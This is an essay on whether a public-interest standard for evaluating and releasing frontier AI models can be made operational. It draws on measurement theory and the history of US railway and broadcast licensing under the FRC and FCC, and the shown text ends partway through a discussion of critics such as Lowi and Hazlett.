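# Can a Public-Interest Standard for AI Evaluation Be Made Operational?

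## What a public-interest standard is, and what would make one operational

A public-interest standard is a legal instruction to permit, refuse or set conditions on something according to whether it serves the public, with little or no definition of what that means. American law contains many of them. In 1934 Congress empowered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service, to make rules "necessary in the public interest", and it used nearly the same words for the stock-market regulator that year. Governments now face a similar choice over the most capable artificial intelligence models. Someone has to decide who tests them, what counts as a bad result, and whether one should stop a company from releasing a model.

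A public-interest standard is operational when its criteria, evidence, threshold, decision-maker, deadline and review are specific enough that competent people applying it separately would usually agree. Without that agreement, applicants cannot know what to prepare, and the outcome depends on who decides. Agreement alone does not make a standard good, because people can also apply an arbitrary rule consistently.

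### Why legislatures write broad mandates

Legislators often know that they are passing an imprecise law. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, gathers scholars' explanations for this. Technical questions may need experts. Politicians may want someone else to take the blame for an unpopular choice. A legislature with hundreds of members may not be able to hold a stable majority for anything more exact. Anticipating every question is also impossible or takes too much effort.

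Disagreement and ignorance of the future probably matter most for a new technology. Legislators who could never agree on a definition of the public interest can all vote for the phrase. According to Brotman's *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (2017), the FCC has maintained that Congress chose the words to give it "maximum flexibility" in a changing industry. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), reasoning that Congress cannot do its job amid "ever changing and more technical problems" unless it can delegate in broad terms. But flexibility has a drawback. Days before stepping down as FCC chairman in 2017, Tom Wheeler called the public interest "a pretty malleable concept".

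Scholars call the result a policy "lottery", since legislators know the rough odds of different outcomes but not which one they will get. As a rough generalisation, Stephenson suggests that agencies tend to interpret the law consistently across issues but change their interpretations over time, while courts vary more between issues but less over time. If this is right, two officials in one agency may agree this year and their successors may overrule them both. A fair test of whether a standard is operational would therefore compare officials ten years apart as well as officials serving at the same time.

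The US Constitution does little to make Congress define an agency's mandate precisely. When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle", the minimum guidance that keeps delegation from becoming a transfer of legislative power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court majority restated that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Only two statutes have ever failed this test, both in 1935. The majority also repeated that "public interest" in a regulatory statute does not mean the general welfare and takes its meaning from the purposes of that statute. This narrows the phrase somewhat. For example, an official may not refuse a radio licence because the applicant's factory pollutes a river. But a mandate can pass the constitutional test and still be too vague to ensure that two officials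 would decide an ordinary case the same way.

### Safety standards and cost-benefit tests

A safety standard limits what the official may consider. Under the Clean Air Act the Environmental Protection Agency sets air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when setting these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* reports that the Court rejected industry's argument that a strict limit might harm workers' health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people they employed.

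A cost-benefit test allows analysts to consider nearly every consequence, but requires them to estimate gains and losses, as far as possible in money, and compare the totals. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A public-interest standard allows almost as many considerations but prescribes no way of combining them. An official may weigh safety against price, or price against local jobs, with no set rule for how much weight each should get.

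### The parts of an operational test

Most of the work of making a mandate operational lies in answering eight questions, set out here for the release of an AI model.

| Part | What the rule-maker has to settle |
|---|---|
| What is judged | The bare model, or the product with its safeguards and tools? |
| Criteria | Which effects count: help with weapons, accuracy, price, jobs? |
| Admissible evidence | The developer's own tests only, or outside tests and complaints too? |
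| Threshold | How much is too much, and can a good result on one criterion offset a bad one on another? |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is unclear? |
| Decision-maker | Agency staff, commissioners, a minister, a licensed private body? |
| Deadline | If the day passes without a decision, may the developer go ahead? |
| Review | Which parts of the decision may a court or appeal body reopen? |

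The dull-looking parts of a standard, such as the rule for what happens when no one acts, can decide cases. Every quarter the FCC announces what share of revenue telephone companies must pay into a fund for rural and poor customers. If the commissioners do nothing for 14 days, the figure takes effect.

Brotman reports that US appeal courts ask three questions when they review a public-interest ruling: whether a factor was legally relevant, whether the agency got the facts right, and whether it balanced the factors reasonably. One scholar he cites thinks courts should look hardest at relevance. On balancing, courts normally intervene only if the agency abused its discretion. But balancing is where a public-interest standard leaves the most room for judgment, so judicial review is unlikely to make different officials weigh the factors in the same way.

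### Frontier models, evaluations and release decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate these models and assume a narrow purpose. A regulator can ask whether a heart monitor is safe for monitoring hearts, but a general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and coach a fraudster, and its developer cannot list all its uses beforehand.

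An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or does with its safeguards on. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the capability itself, describing a high score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning", for example. Agents, which are systems that take many steps and use tools, are harder to test because testers have to judge a whole course of action, and a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a faulty test set-up rather than from the agent.

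In a release decision, a developer decides whether, when, to whom and on what conditions to make a model available. Evaluations can inform this decision but cannot settle it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) separates evaluation from risk assessment, the prior work of identifying possible harms and deciding how much of each is acceptable. Evaluation then tests whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. A laboratory can establish that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but further testing cannot establish whether 30% is too much. In the risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk before measuring it.

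Regulators have mostly required evaluations without specifying how to do them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires some developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and El Filali and Bedar conclude that this shifts the job of defining an evaluation onto the developers.

### From a concept to a score

Political scientists faced this problem when they wanted to score countries on things like democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed a scheme with four levels. The top level is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. Researchers choose among these meanings to form the second level, a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition. The third level is the indicators, which are the procedures for scoring, and the fourth is the scores.

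In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to AI, using the example of measuring how much text a system produces that demeans social groups. The evaluators first pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define demeaning text by patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, annotators count its occurrences in each output, and the sum is the score. Someone also has to choose the annotators, who could be sociolinguists, who know the patterns, members of the groups, who have firsthand experience, or crowdworkers, who cost less.

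Suppose a colleague objects that the patterns leave out common slurs. More careful counting will not help, because the fault is in the definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating disputes about definitions from disputes about measurement also lets policymakers, users and members of affected groups debate the definition without having to read the scoring code. This seems right for a public-interest standard, since most of the political disagreement is about the definition.

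A measurement is valid if the scores capture the concept as defined. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether on another day or with another scorer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which is about using AI models to grade other models, calls consistency over time test-retest reliability. Counting the words in job applications is very reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of the applicants. Officials need reliable measurements to apply a standard consistently, but their agreement is only useful if the measurements are also valid.

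Academic AI benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure and a statistical basis for comparing results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for concepts like "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

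### Two reviewers and a chatbot

A hypothetical law lets a company release a chatbot only if the release "serves the public". Ruth and Omar review the same application separately. Ruth approves it because people who cannot afford a tutor or a doctor's visit will get help. Omar refuses it because the chatbot will sometimes confidently give wrong health advice and will put call-centre workers out of work. They may agree on every fact, and neither has misread the law.

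The regulator then issues three criteria, all of which a chatbot must meet. It may assist with at most 4 (2%) of 200 test requests for help with serious crimes. It must answer at least 90% of 500 health questions as a panel of doctors would. The company must offer a free version. This chatbot assists with 3 of the crime requests, answers 455 of the health questions (91%) as the panel would, and has a free version. Ruth and Omar both approve it, and the company could have predicted that they would.

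Nobody answered Omar's objection. Whoever wrote the list decided that jobs do not count, so the approval Omar signed never mentions the call-centre workers.

The rule for combining the criteria also reflects an unstated choice. A rival chatbot that assists with 6 of the 200 crimes but answers 97% of the health questions correctly and has a free version would fail. If the regulator had instead averaged the three results (share of crimes refused, share of health answers correct, 100 for a free version), the rival would have scored 98 and the approved chatbot 96.5.

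Chance can also affect the result. Even if the 200 requests are a random draw from everything criminals might ask, a chatbot whose true rate of assistance is 2.5%, above the limit, would pass about 44% of the time. The burden of proof therefore matters. If the company must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, it needs a result of 0 out of 200, and the approved chatbot fails. A regulator who had to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 2% would need at least 8 out of 200. Results from 1 to 7 are too weak to prove either case, so they go against whichever side carries the burden.

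Scoring also requires some judgement, because a person still has to decide whether a vague, half-useful reply counts as assistance. The benchmark review gives an idea of how much agreement a written guide produces. Bean and colleagues gave 29 experts a shared codebook and had 46 papers reviewed twice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers averaged 0.524 across 30 questions. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 times in 100.

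Writing the criteria down also reveals conflicts between them. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse more criminal requests, the chatbot may also refuse honest questions about overdoses, which lowers its health score. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that, in general, the more concrete an AI rule becomes, the more it exposes goals that nobody can satisfy together. This may be another reason legislators like the vague phrase.

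### Four ways a broad mandate gets content

Regulators, courts and legislatures have made broad mandates specific through numerical criteria, lists of factors, required procedures and case-by-case rulings, usually in combination.

The telephone fund shows that a list of criteria can guide decisions, but leaves the threshold open without a rule for combining them. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether a substantial majority of households already subscribes to it, and whether carriers are deploying it. Congress called the level of service "evolving", so the services covered can change while the criteria stay the same. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court majority read each criterion as mandatory, but three dissenting justices thought the FCC could trade them off, and so could subsidise an essential service that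 few people had bought.

A number closes that gap only if it is set at a useful level. The challengers in that case wanted a fixed cap on what the FCC could raise. The majority replied with a hypothetical cap of $5 trillion, which any official could apply the same way but which would be too high to restrain anyone.

A required procedure obliges officials to do certain work before they decide, but leaves the decision open. The cost-benefit analysis of US regulations is an example, though it has not worked entirely well. The White House replaced its 2003 instructions to agencies in 2023 and reinstated them in 2025. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, agencies depart substantially from the required analysis, and neither version of the instructions would be likely to fix this.

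Case-by-case rulings need the least agreement at the start. The regulator decides one application at a time, and later applicants study the decisions to guess what it wants. American radio regulators worked this way from 1927, when Congress first told them to license stations in the public interest.

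## From railways to radio, 1920 to 1965: defining the public interest case by case

Congress took the wording of the standard it gave radio regulators in 1927 from the law of warehouses and railways. In *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1870s case about Chicago grain elevators, the Supreme Court ruled that a state may regulate private property whose use is "affected with a public interest". *The "Public Interest" Standard* (Krasnow and Goodman, 1998) traces the longer phrase, "public interest, convenience and necessity", to an Illinois railway statute of 1887. Congress adapted it in the Transportation Act of 1920, which required a railway to get a certificate of convenience and necessity from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, before building a new line. The commission could also approve one railway's takeover of another if it found the deal to be in the public interest.

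An official deciding whether a district needs a second railway can look at evidence such as freight volumes, fares and how full the trains are. Still, the phrase "public interest" was loose enough that it could be challenged. When the commission let the New York Central Railroad lease several other lines, a company that held railway shares sued, arguing among other things that the phrase gave the commissioners no standard at all. In *New York Central Securities v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court called this "a mistaken assumption" and tied the phrase to the Act's purpose, which was adequate transport, run economically and efficiently, with the best use of railway facilities.

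This is an early form of the rule that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute, which the Court restated in 2025. But a merger may save money and also leave a small town with fewer trains, and the 1920 Act did not specify how much saving would justify how large a loss of service. The method also depends on how clear the statute's purposes are, and in radio they were much less clear.

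### How the phrase reached radio

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence to any citizen who asked for one, because Congress assumed that there would be enough frequencies for everyone. By November 1925, almost 600 stations filled every broadcasting channel, and the Secretary had 175 more applications. That month Herbert Hoover, then Secretary, told a conference of broadcasters that "the ether is a public medium" and that only a public benefit could justify using it. The delegates generally liked the idea but, according to Krasnow and Goodman, then got stuck, apparently because nobody could produce an acceptable definition.

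In 1926 a federal court and the acting Attorney General concluded that Hoover could not even hold stations to their assigned frequencies. Between that July and the following February, almost 200 new stations went on the air, using whatever wavelengths they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote that "nobody could be heard" with so many stations broadcasting.

Congress therefore needed someone to choose among broadcasters. Politicians, educators, labour activists and religious groups feared that commercial owners would shut them out, so they asked for common carriage, which would require stations to sell airtime to anyone who wanted it, as a telephone company has to carry anyone's call. Station owners wanted to control their own programmes. According to *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters,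 Congress rejected common carriage in the Acts of 1927 and 1934 and instead required licensees to operate in the public interest. This left the groups without a right to buy airtime, and how much the requirement helped them depended on how regulators interpreted it.

Clarence Dill, the senator in charge of the 1927 bill, recalled that the drafters could not agree on a standard. A young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission suggested "public interest, convenience and necessity", and Dill thought it "sounded pretty good". Dill told this story to Newton Minow, a former chairman of the FCC, and Krasnow and Goodman repeat it from a book that Minow co-wrote. The account is second-hand, so details may have been embellished over time, but it fits the rest of the record, since no one defined the phrase in the debates, the committee reports or the Act.

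Dill seems to have wanted it that way, at least at first. *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow* (Chamberlin, 1982) cites an interview in which he described the job as setting up a commission and giving it authority to regulate as circumstances required. But at a Senate hearing in 1928, a year after the Act passed, Dill was displeased that the commissioners had not provided a clear definition.

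### The Federal Radio Commission decides who stays on the air

When the new Federal Radio Commission (FRC) first met in March 1927, more than 730 stations were trying to use 90 channels. The FRC's application form asked how much time a station gave each week to entertainment, religion, commerce, education, farming and fraternal societies. Applicants also had to explain why their operation would be in the public convenience, interest and necessity. That standard had no definition, so applicants could offer their own.

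In July 1928 the commissioners made 164 stations justify staying on the air in two weeks of hearings. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, records that 62 fewer broadcasters remained at the end. Fewer than half of the 164 avoided a penalty, such as lower power or a probationary licence. The commissioners published the principles behind these decisions on August 23, after the hearings, so the stations had argued their cases without seeing them.

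The commissioners declined to define the phrase. They wrote that a definition that would foresee everything was "manifestly impossible", and they expected the Supreme Court to supply one gradually, through rulings on particular facts. They offered general principles instead, some of which needed far more judgement than others. It took little judgement to check whether a transmitter had drifted more than 500 cycles from its frequency, or whether a station had announced its schedule in the newspapers. Other principles had exceptions. The commissioners thought that playing phonograph records wasted a channel in a big city, where people could buy the records, but perhaps not in a farming town. They also thought that reading out merchandise prices usually annoyed listeners, except possibly in Iowa, where broadcasters had "succeeded in making an impressive demonstration" that people liked it.

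The most important idea, which came at the end, was that the test was "a comparative and not an absolute standard" because there were more applicants than channels. Stations that gave the least service "must be sacrificed for those who give the most". A comparative test has no threshold, so a station could lose its licence without getting any worse if a better applicant turned up. This helps officials, who never have to say how good is good enough. But they still need a way to weigh one station's good music against another's good farm reports, and the FRC had not provided one.

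The commissioners tried again to define the public interest in 1929, when three Chicago-area stations competed for better facilities in the *Great Lakes* case. They compared a station to a power company, which has duties to its customers, and concluded that a station should meet the "tastes, needs, and desires" of all substantial groups of listeners with a well-rounded programme. They listed what it should include but refused to say how many minutes each item should get: classical and lighter music, religion, education, public events, discussion of public questions, weather, market reports, news and matters of interest to the whole family.

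*Great Lakes* also contained something close to a decision rule. When two stations sought the same frequency, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the advantage, unless their programmes differed substantially, in which case the station with the better programmes won. This rule is more usable than anything in the 1928 statement, though the outcome still depends on how the decision-maker interprets "substantially" and "better". An appeal court overruled part of the decision, but according to Chamberlin the judges did not challenge any of its main ideas about programming.

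The commissioners also disfavoured "propaganda stations", their term for stations that existed to spread one creed or opinion, because there was not room for every school of thought to have one. Existing religious stations could stay on the air, but mostly on worse channels or at limited hours. The commissioners thus used a principle meant to protect listeners from discrimination to justify favouring some speakers over others.

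### Brinkley and Shuler

John Brinkley ran station KFKB in Milford, Kansas, and a hospital where he implanted goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. Three times a day he read out listeners' letters, diagnosed the writers and prescribed for them. On April 1, 1930, he prescribed for 44 people and told 34 of them to buy his own numbered remedies. From February to April of that year the station took in $37,901, about 91% of it from his hospital and the association of druggists who sold the remedies.

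The FRC voted three to two against renewing the licence. The majority found that Brinkley endangered public health by prescribing for patients he had not seen, and that he ran the station only for himself. An appeal court upheld the refusal in 1931. The law forbade the FRC to censor programmes, but the judges reasoned that censorship meant inspecting material before broadcast, and the commissioners had only considered past conduct. The applicant had to prove that renewal would serve the public, and the court would accept the commissioners' findings of fact unless they were "manifestly against the evidence".

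The same court ruled the following year on Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister who controlled station KGEF. Shuler had attacked judges, the bar association, Jews and the Catholic Church, and courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice in his radio talks. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed prominent man and would reveal it unless he received a hundred dollars, and several people paid. An examiner heard 90 witnesses and recommended renewing the station's license. The commissioners considered the same evidence and refused, and the court upheld their decision.

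The two cases are discouraging evidence about the standard, even though most people would probably think that the public was better off without Brinkley's prescriptions. The commissioners split three to two in one case and disagreed with their own examiner in the other. Both stations were extreme, so agreement should have been easiest there. The judges did not make the weighing more uniform, because they confirmed only that past programmes were relevant and that evidence supported the findings, and left the rest to the FRC. Broadcasters could learn from the decisions that Shuler had gone too far, but not how harshly they could criticise a judge on the air.

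### *NBC v. United States*: the phrase survives

The FCC replaced the FRC in 1934 and inherited the phrase. The phrase's main constitutional test concerned the contracts between stations and national networks. At the end of 1938, NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85% of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts usually barred affiliates from carrying any other network's programmes. In 1939 the Mutual network bought exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the broadcasts to stations everywhere, including NBC and CBS affiliates in towns that had no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games.

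After an investigation with 73 days of hearings, the FCC announced in 1941 that it would refuse a licence to any station with such a contract. It also banned several related practices, including long affiliations, which it eventually capped at two years. The networks sued, arguing that Congress had never given the FCC this power, and that if "public interest" did cover such rules, the phrase was too vague and the delegation was unconstitutional.

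In *NBC v. United States* (1943) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two. Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion rests on scarcity. Since radio could not accommodate everyone, someone had to choose among applicants, and technical fitness could not decide between two who were both qualified. The FCC therefore had to supervise radio traffic to prevent interference, and it also had "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Frankfurter gave the example of a town with room for only two stations. If one qualified applicant got both licences and broadcast the same service on each, the stations would not interfere with each other, but one frequency would be wasted.

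Frankfurter defined the public interest with words from elsewhere in the Act, where Congress told the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". He answered the vagueness argument in one paragraph, mostly by quoting *New York Central Securities*. He also repeated an earlier statement that the phrase was "as concrete as the complicated factors for judgment" in such a field allowed. He left it to the FCC to decide whether the rules were wise.

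Justice Frank Murphy dissented, but he did not think the standard was indefinite. Like the majority, he interpreted it from its context in the statute, but he reached the opposite result. He relied on the list of things that Congress told applicants to disclose, such as citizenship, character, finances and technical fitness. The list did not include network contracts, and he thought Congress would have mentioned a power to remake the industry if it had intended to grant one.

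The network rules were fairly operational because anyone can read a contract and see whether it runs for more than two years. To get there, the FCC picked out one practice, collected evidence that it harmed listeners and wrote a rule for future cases. It had much more trouble judging a whole station.

### The Blue Book and the 1960 list

For much of the 1930s and early 1940s, the FCC did not routinely check what stations seeking renewal had broadcast. When it began to check, it found many gaps between what owners had promised and what they had aired. In March 1946, its staff set out a remedy in a policy document that became known as the Blue Book because of its cover. Charles Siepmann, a former BBC executive, was one of its three main contributors.

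The FCC proposed to look at four things when it issued or renewed a licence: programmes without sponsors, local live programmes, discussion of public issues, and excessive advertising. It also proposed standard definitions for station logs, because stations had no agreed meaning for terms like "commercial". A 15-minute programme could contain five minutes of advertising and still be logged as unsponsored. Under the new definition, an advertisement in the middle made the programme commercial. The staff had also noticed that some stations improved their figures by airing unsponsored programmes after 11 p.m., when few people were listening, so they proposed to count the different parts of the day separately.

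These definitions were careful, and two clerks using them would probably have produced nearly the same totals. But the FCC never said what total was enough. It asked for a "reasonable" proportion of unsponsored time and for public discussion "in reasonable sufficiency".

The Blue Book had little effect anyway. Broadcasters protested loudly, and the FCC neither enforced it vigorously nor repudiated it. The test case was WBAL, a Baltimore station owned by the Hearst newspaper company. The station had allegedly broken promises made when it got permission to increase its transmitting power, and a group that included the newspaper columnist Drew Pearson applied for its licence. In 1951 the commissioners voted four to two to renew Hearst's licence, and Kahn treats that decision as the end of the Blue Book.

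In the late 1950s the public learned that producers had rigged television quiz shows and that record companies had bribed radio stations to play their songs. The FCC held 19 days of hearings with more than 90 witnesses, and in 1960 it listed 14 elements "usually necessary" to serve the public. They included local self-expression, children's programmes, service to minority groups, sport, weather and entertainment. Almost any station would have offered at least one of these, and the FCC added that they were not a "rigid mold or fixed formula". It also dropped one of the Blue Book's four main concerns, finding no reason to prefer unsponsored programmes to sponsored ones.

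The more consequential change in 1960 required owners to canvass the public and consult local leaders about what the community needed, then explain in their applications how they would respond. The commissioners chose this procedure partly because the First Amendment and the ban on censorship kept them from judging individual programmes. An official can check whether an owner interviewed the mayor and the head of the farmers' union much more easily than whether the resulting programmes were any good. However, an owner can survey the community diligently and still provide a poor service.

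The sequence fits Stephenson's suggestion that agencies change their interpretations over time. Unsponsored programmes were a central test in 1946 and irrelevant in 1960, although the statute's wording had not changed.

### The comparative hearing

The FCC held comparative hearings to choose among rival applicants for one licence. Until 1965 it had no clear standards for choosing, and critics, including the economist Ronald Coase and the judge Henry Friendly, could point to many inconsistent decisions. That year the commissioners issued a policy statement that set two aims, the best practicable service and the widest spread of control over the media, and ranked the factors relevant to them.

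| Factor | Weight | What an official still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading control of the media | "Primary significance" | Whether large holdings elsewhere in the state count for more than a small local weekly |
| Owners who work full-time at the station | "Substantial importance", and more if they live locally | Which jobs carry real responsibility |
| Proposed programmes | Only "material and substantial" differences count | Whether a difference shows "superior devotion to public service" |
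| Past broadcasting record | None if average, substantial if unusually good or poor | What counts as average |
| Efficient use of the frequency | Depends on the facts | How much a technical advantage is worth |
| Character | Serious faults may disqualify | Which faults are serious |

This was an advance on a list of 14 kinds of programme, because applicants could see that owning the local newspaper would hurt their application and that promising to manage the station in person would help. But the commission still had no rule for combining the factors, so nobody could say whether one primary advantage outweighed two substantial ones. The commissioners acknowledged that the factors "cannot be assigned absolute values" and that new members of the commission might see things differently. Two commissioners dissented because they thought even this much guidance took away too much flexibility.

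The contest for Boston's channel 5 was an early and expensive test of the criteria. In 1957 the FCC gave the channel to WHDH, which also had AM and FM radio stations and was owned by the publisher of the *Boston Herald* and *Traveler*. It then emerged that the publisher had lunched privately with the FCC's chairman while the case was pending. Years of litigation and temporary licences followed, and the FCC eventually opened the channel to rivals, including a local group, Boston Broadcasters.

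In 1966 a hearing examiner recommended WHDH, giving most weight to its past record. WHDH had run a station for years, on the whole acceptably, while its rivals could offer only promises. In the examiner's view, that record could outweigh the drawback of its newspaper connection.

The commissioners reviewed his decision and reversed it in January 1969. They began with WHDH's past record, which they judged to be average. Under the 1965 rule an average record counted for nothing, so the examiner's main reason for choosing WHDH no longer applied. On control of the media, WHDH was plainly the weakest applicant because of its newspaper and radio stations. On who would run the station, Boston Broadcasters did well because several of its owners planned to work there. WHDH had no remaining advantage to outweigh these two factors, so the commissioners gave the licence to Boston Broadcasters.

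The examiner and the commissioners had the same factors and the same hearing record, but they disagreed about whether several years of acceptable television should count in an applicant's favour. In the WBAL case the commissioners had taken the same view as the examiner, preferring Hearst's established service to the plans of Pearson's group even though Hearst owned newspapers in the same city. The 1965 statement was little help because its first footnote left aside contests against an owner seeking renewal. The commissioners applied it to such a contest anyway, then explained on reconsideration that WHDH was not a typical renewal applicant.

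Other station owners were alarmed, and the FCC reversed course in 1970 with a policy that, in Kahn's account, virtually guaranteed renewal unless a station's programmes had serious deficiencies. A court struck down the policy in 1971. The FCC went back to deciding case by case and consistently favoured existing owners, so that a merely acceptable record, which had counted for nothing two years earlier, was now nearly enough for renewal.

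Boston Broadcasters went on the air in March 1972, almost 15 years after the FCC first awarded the channel. The newspaper, which had depended on the station's profits, closed as a separate paper that year.

### *Bechtel v. FCC*

The FCC preferred owners who worked at their stations, an arrangement it called "integration" of ownership and management. In 1965 the commissioners wrote of a "likelihood of greater sensitivity to an area's changing needs" when owners took part in the daily work. This was a plausible guess, but they gave no data to support it. Over the years the preference became one of the factors that most often decided cases, and applicants arranged their companies to earn credit for it.

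Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, and planned to hire a professional manager rather than run it herself. The FCC preferred a rival whose owners promised to run the station themselves. Bechtel argued that this preference made no sense. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington told the FCC to answer her argument, and in 1993, after reading the answer, it held the preference arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

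The judges rejected the FCC's argument that owners who ran their own stations would care more about them, know more about the town and answer more readily for mistakes. They reasoned that an owner who lives elsewhere has just as much money at stake and can hire a manager who knows the town better. The preference for owners who ran their own stations also did not apply to people who bought existing stations, as most owners had. The commissioners had written in 1965 that winning applicants should permanently keep their promises to run their stations, but by the 1990s a winner could sell the station or stop managing it after a year. The Boston group had kept its station longer, selling it in 1982 for $220 million.

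The FCC's own experience counted most against it. It had applied the preference for 28 years and could produce no evidence that stations run by their owners served listeners any better. The judges accepted that a regulator must sometimes act on a prediction, but held that it must then check whether the prediction came true. The FCC could have checked at almost any time by comparing owner-managed stations with the rest. Officials had learned to apply the preference fairly consistently, down to calculating the percentage of a company's ownership that would work at the station, but they had not found out whether that percentage made any difference to the service listeners received.

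The ruling left the FCC without one of the main factors in its comparisons. The FCC suspended comparative hearings in 1994, and Congress replaced most of them with auctions in 1997.

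## The critics, 1950s to 1990s: vagueness, favouritism and capture

The economist Ronald Coase proposed selling radio frequencies in 1959, almost four decades before Congress replaced most comparative hearings with auctions. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) sets out his answer to the scarcity argument that the Supreme Court had accepted in *NBC*. Coase pointed out that nearly every resource is scarce. If one person grew wheat on a field while another used it as a car park, they would interfere with each other much as two stations on one frequency do. The usual remedy is to give someone an exclusive right to the field and let people buy and sell that right, so nobody has to decide whether wheat or parking better serves the public.

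Coase's plan would have removed the public-interest test from licensing rather than clarifying it, and Congress was slow to accept it. According to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, lotteries replaced comparative hearings in 1981, and Congress authorised auctions only in 1993, initially excluding radio and television. A lottery treats all applicants alike only because it does not try to find the best one.

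Other critics objected to the standard itself. They charged that "public interest" had no content, that it encouraged organised groups to bargain over favours, and that it let the regulated industry take control. These charges need different evidence, because a phrase can be empty without anyone profiting from it, and an industry can take control even when the rule is clear.

### Is the phrase empty?

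Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, made the most practical version of this complaint in a 1962 lecture at Harvard on administrative agencies' need for better-defined standards. Randolph (1999) writes that he came to the bench with "vast practical experience" of such agencies. Friendly thought people were dissatisfied with the agencies largely because they could not predict decisions or understand the reasons for them. He thought Congress did not have to fix this alone, since an agency could define its own standards as it gained experience.

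The law professor Bernard Schwartz, who had been chief counsel to a congressional investigation of the FCC, had already given examples in *Comparative Television and the Chancellor's Foot* (1959). He compared the FCC's television awards and argued that the commissioners gave a factor great weight in one case and little in the next. This charge was damaging but hard to prove, because each case involved several factors. A locally owned applicant could win one contest and another could lose the next, even if the FCC gave local ownership the same weight in both. Only someone who knew the weights could tell whether the FCC had been consistent, and it had not published any.

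The political scientist Frank Sorauf went further and attacked the concept of the public interest. In 1962 he wrote that, at its most primitive, the phrase was "little more than rationalization for some particular group's interests". He had earlier accepted one modest use for it, as an "uncomfortable and persistent reminder" of people no organisation represents.

Both remarks appear in Short's *In Search of the Public Interest* (2023), the best empirical test of the charge. Short counted 1,280 uses of "public interest" in the federal code and examined how four agencies had applied such standards since the early twentieth century. Three were federal regulators reviewing mergers of railways, communications companies and power companies. The fourth was California's water board, which decides who may take water from rivers. Short coded each sampled decision for the agency's definition of the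 public interest, the discretion it claimed, the parties' arguments and which of those arguments succeeded.

The agencies mostly stated a definition and kept to it. When a definition changed significantly, it was usually because of a new statute or a court ruling. The California board claimed broad discretion in only six cases and expressly disclaimed it in 19%. Its decisions contained 255 appeals to values written into statute, such as protecting fish or supplying local homes, and 20 to other values. In most of the settings Short studied, economic arguments were the most common and the most successful.

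This is good evidence against the strongest form of the charge, but it does not refute Friendly's complaint. Short deliberately chose proceedings in which agencies explained themselves. In a separate check of rules issued by the aviation and securities regulators, Short found none that defined the public interest or explained why the rule served it. The sample also left out comparative broadcasting hearings, where Schwartz had found his examples. Even with a stable definition, different officials may reach different results. Two officials may agree that a railway merger should bring adequate service at reasonable cost, but disagree about whether a particular merger will. To test that, a researcher would have to give the same file to several officials separately.

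### Bargaining among organised groups

Theodore Lowi, another political scientist, was more worried about who would decide what the phrase meant. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969) he argued that when a legislature delegates broadly, it passes a political conflict to an agency without settling it. Groups with lawyers and lobbyists then bargain there, and officials treat the bargain as the public interest. Lowi wanted courts to strike down vague delegations, as they had in 1935, and agencies to make formal rules early.

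Radio may be an example. In 1926 a court ordered one station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the frequency of an older one, which in effect gave the older station a property right. Congress passed the Radio Act a few months later. Moss and Fein summarise a 1990 article in which Hazlett argued that the Act was a deal to stop such rights from spreading. In his account, established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in exchange for protection from newcomers, and politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium.

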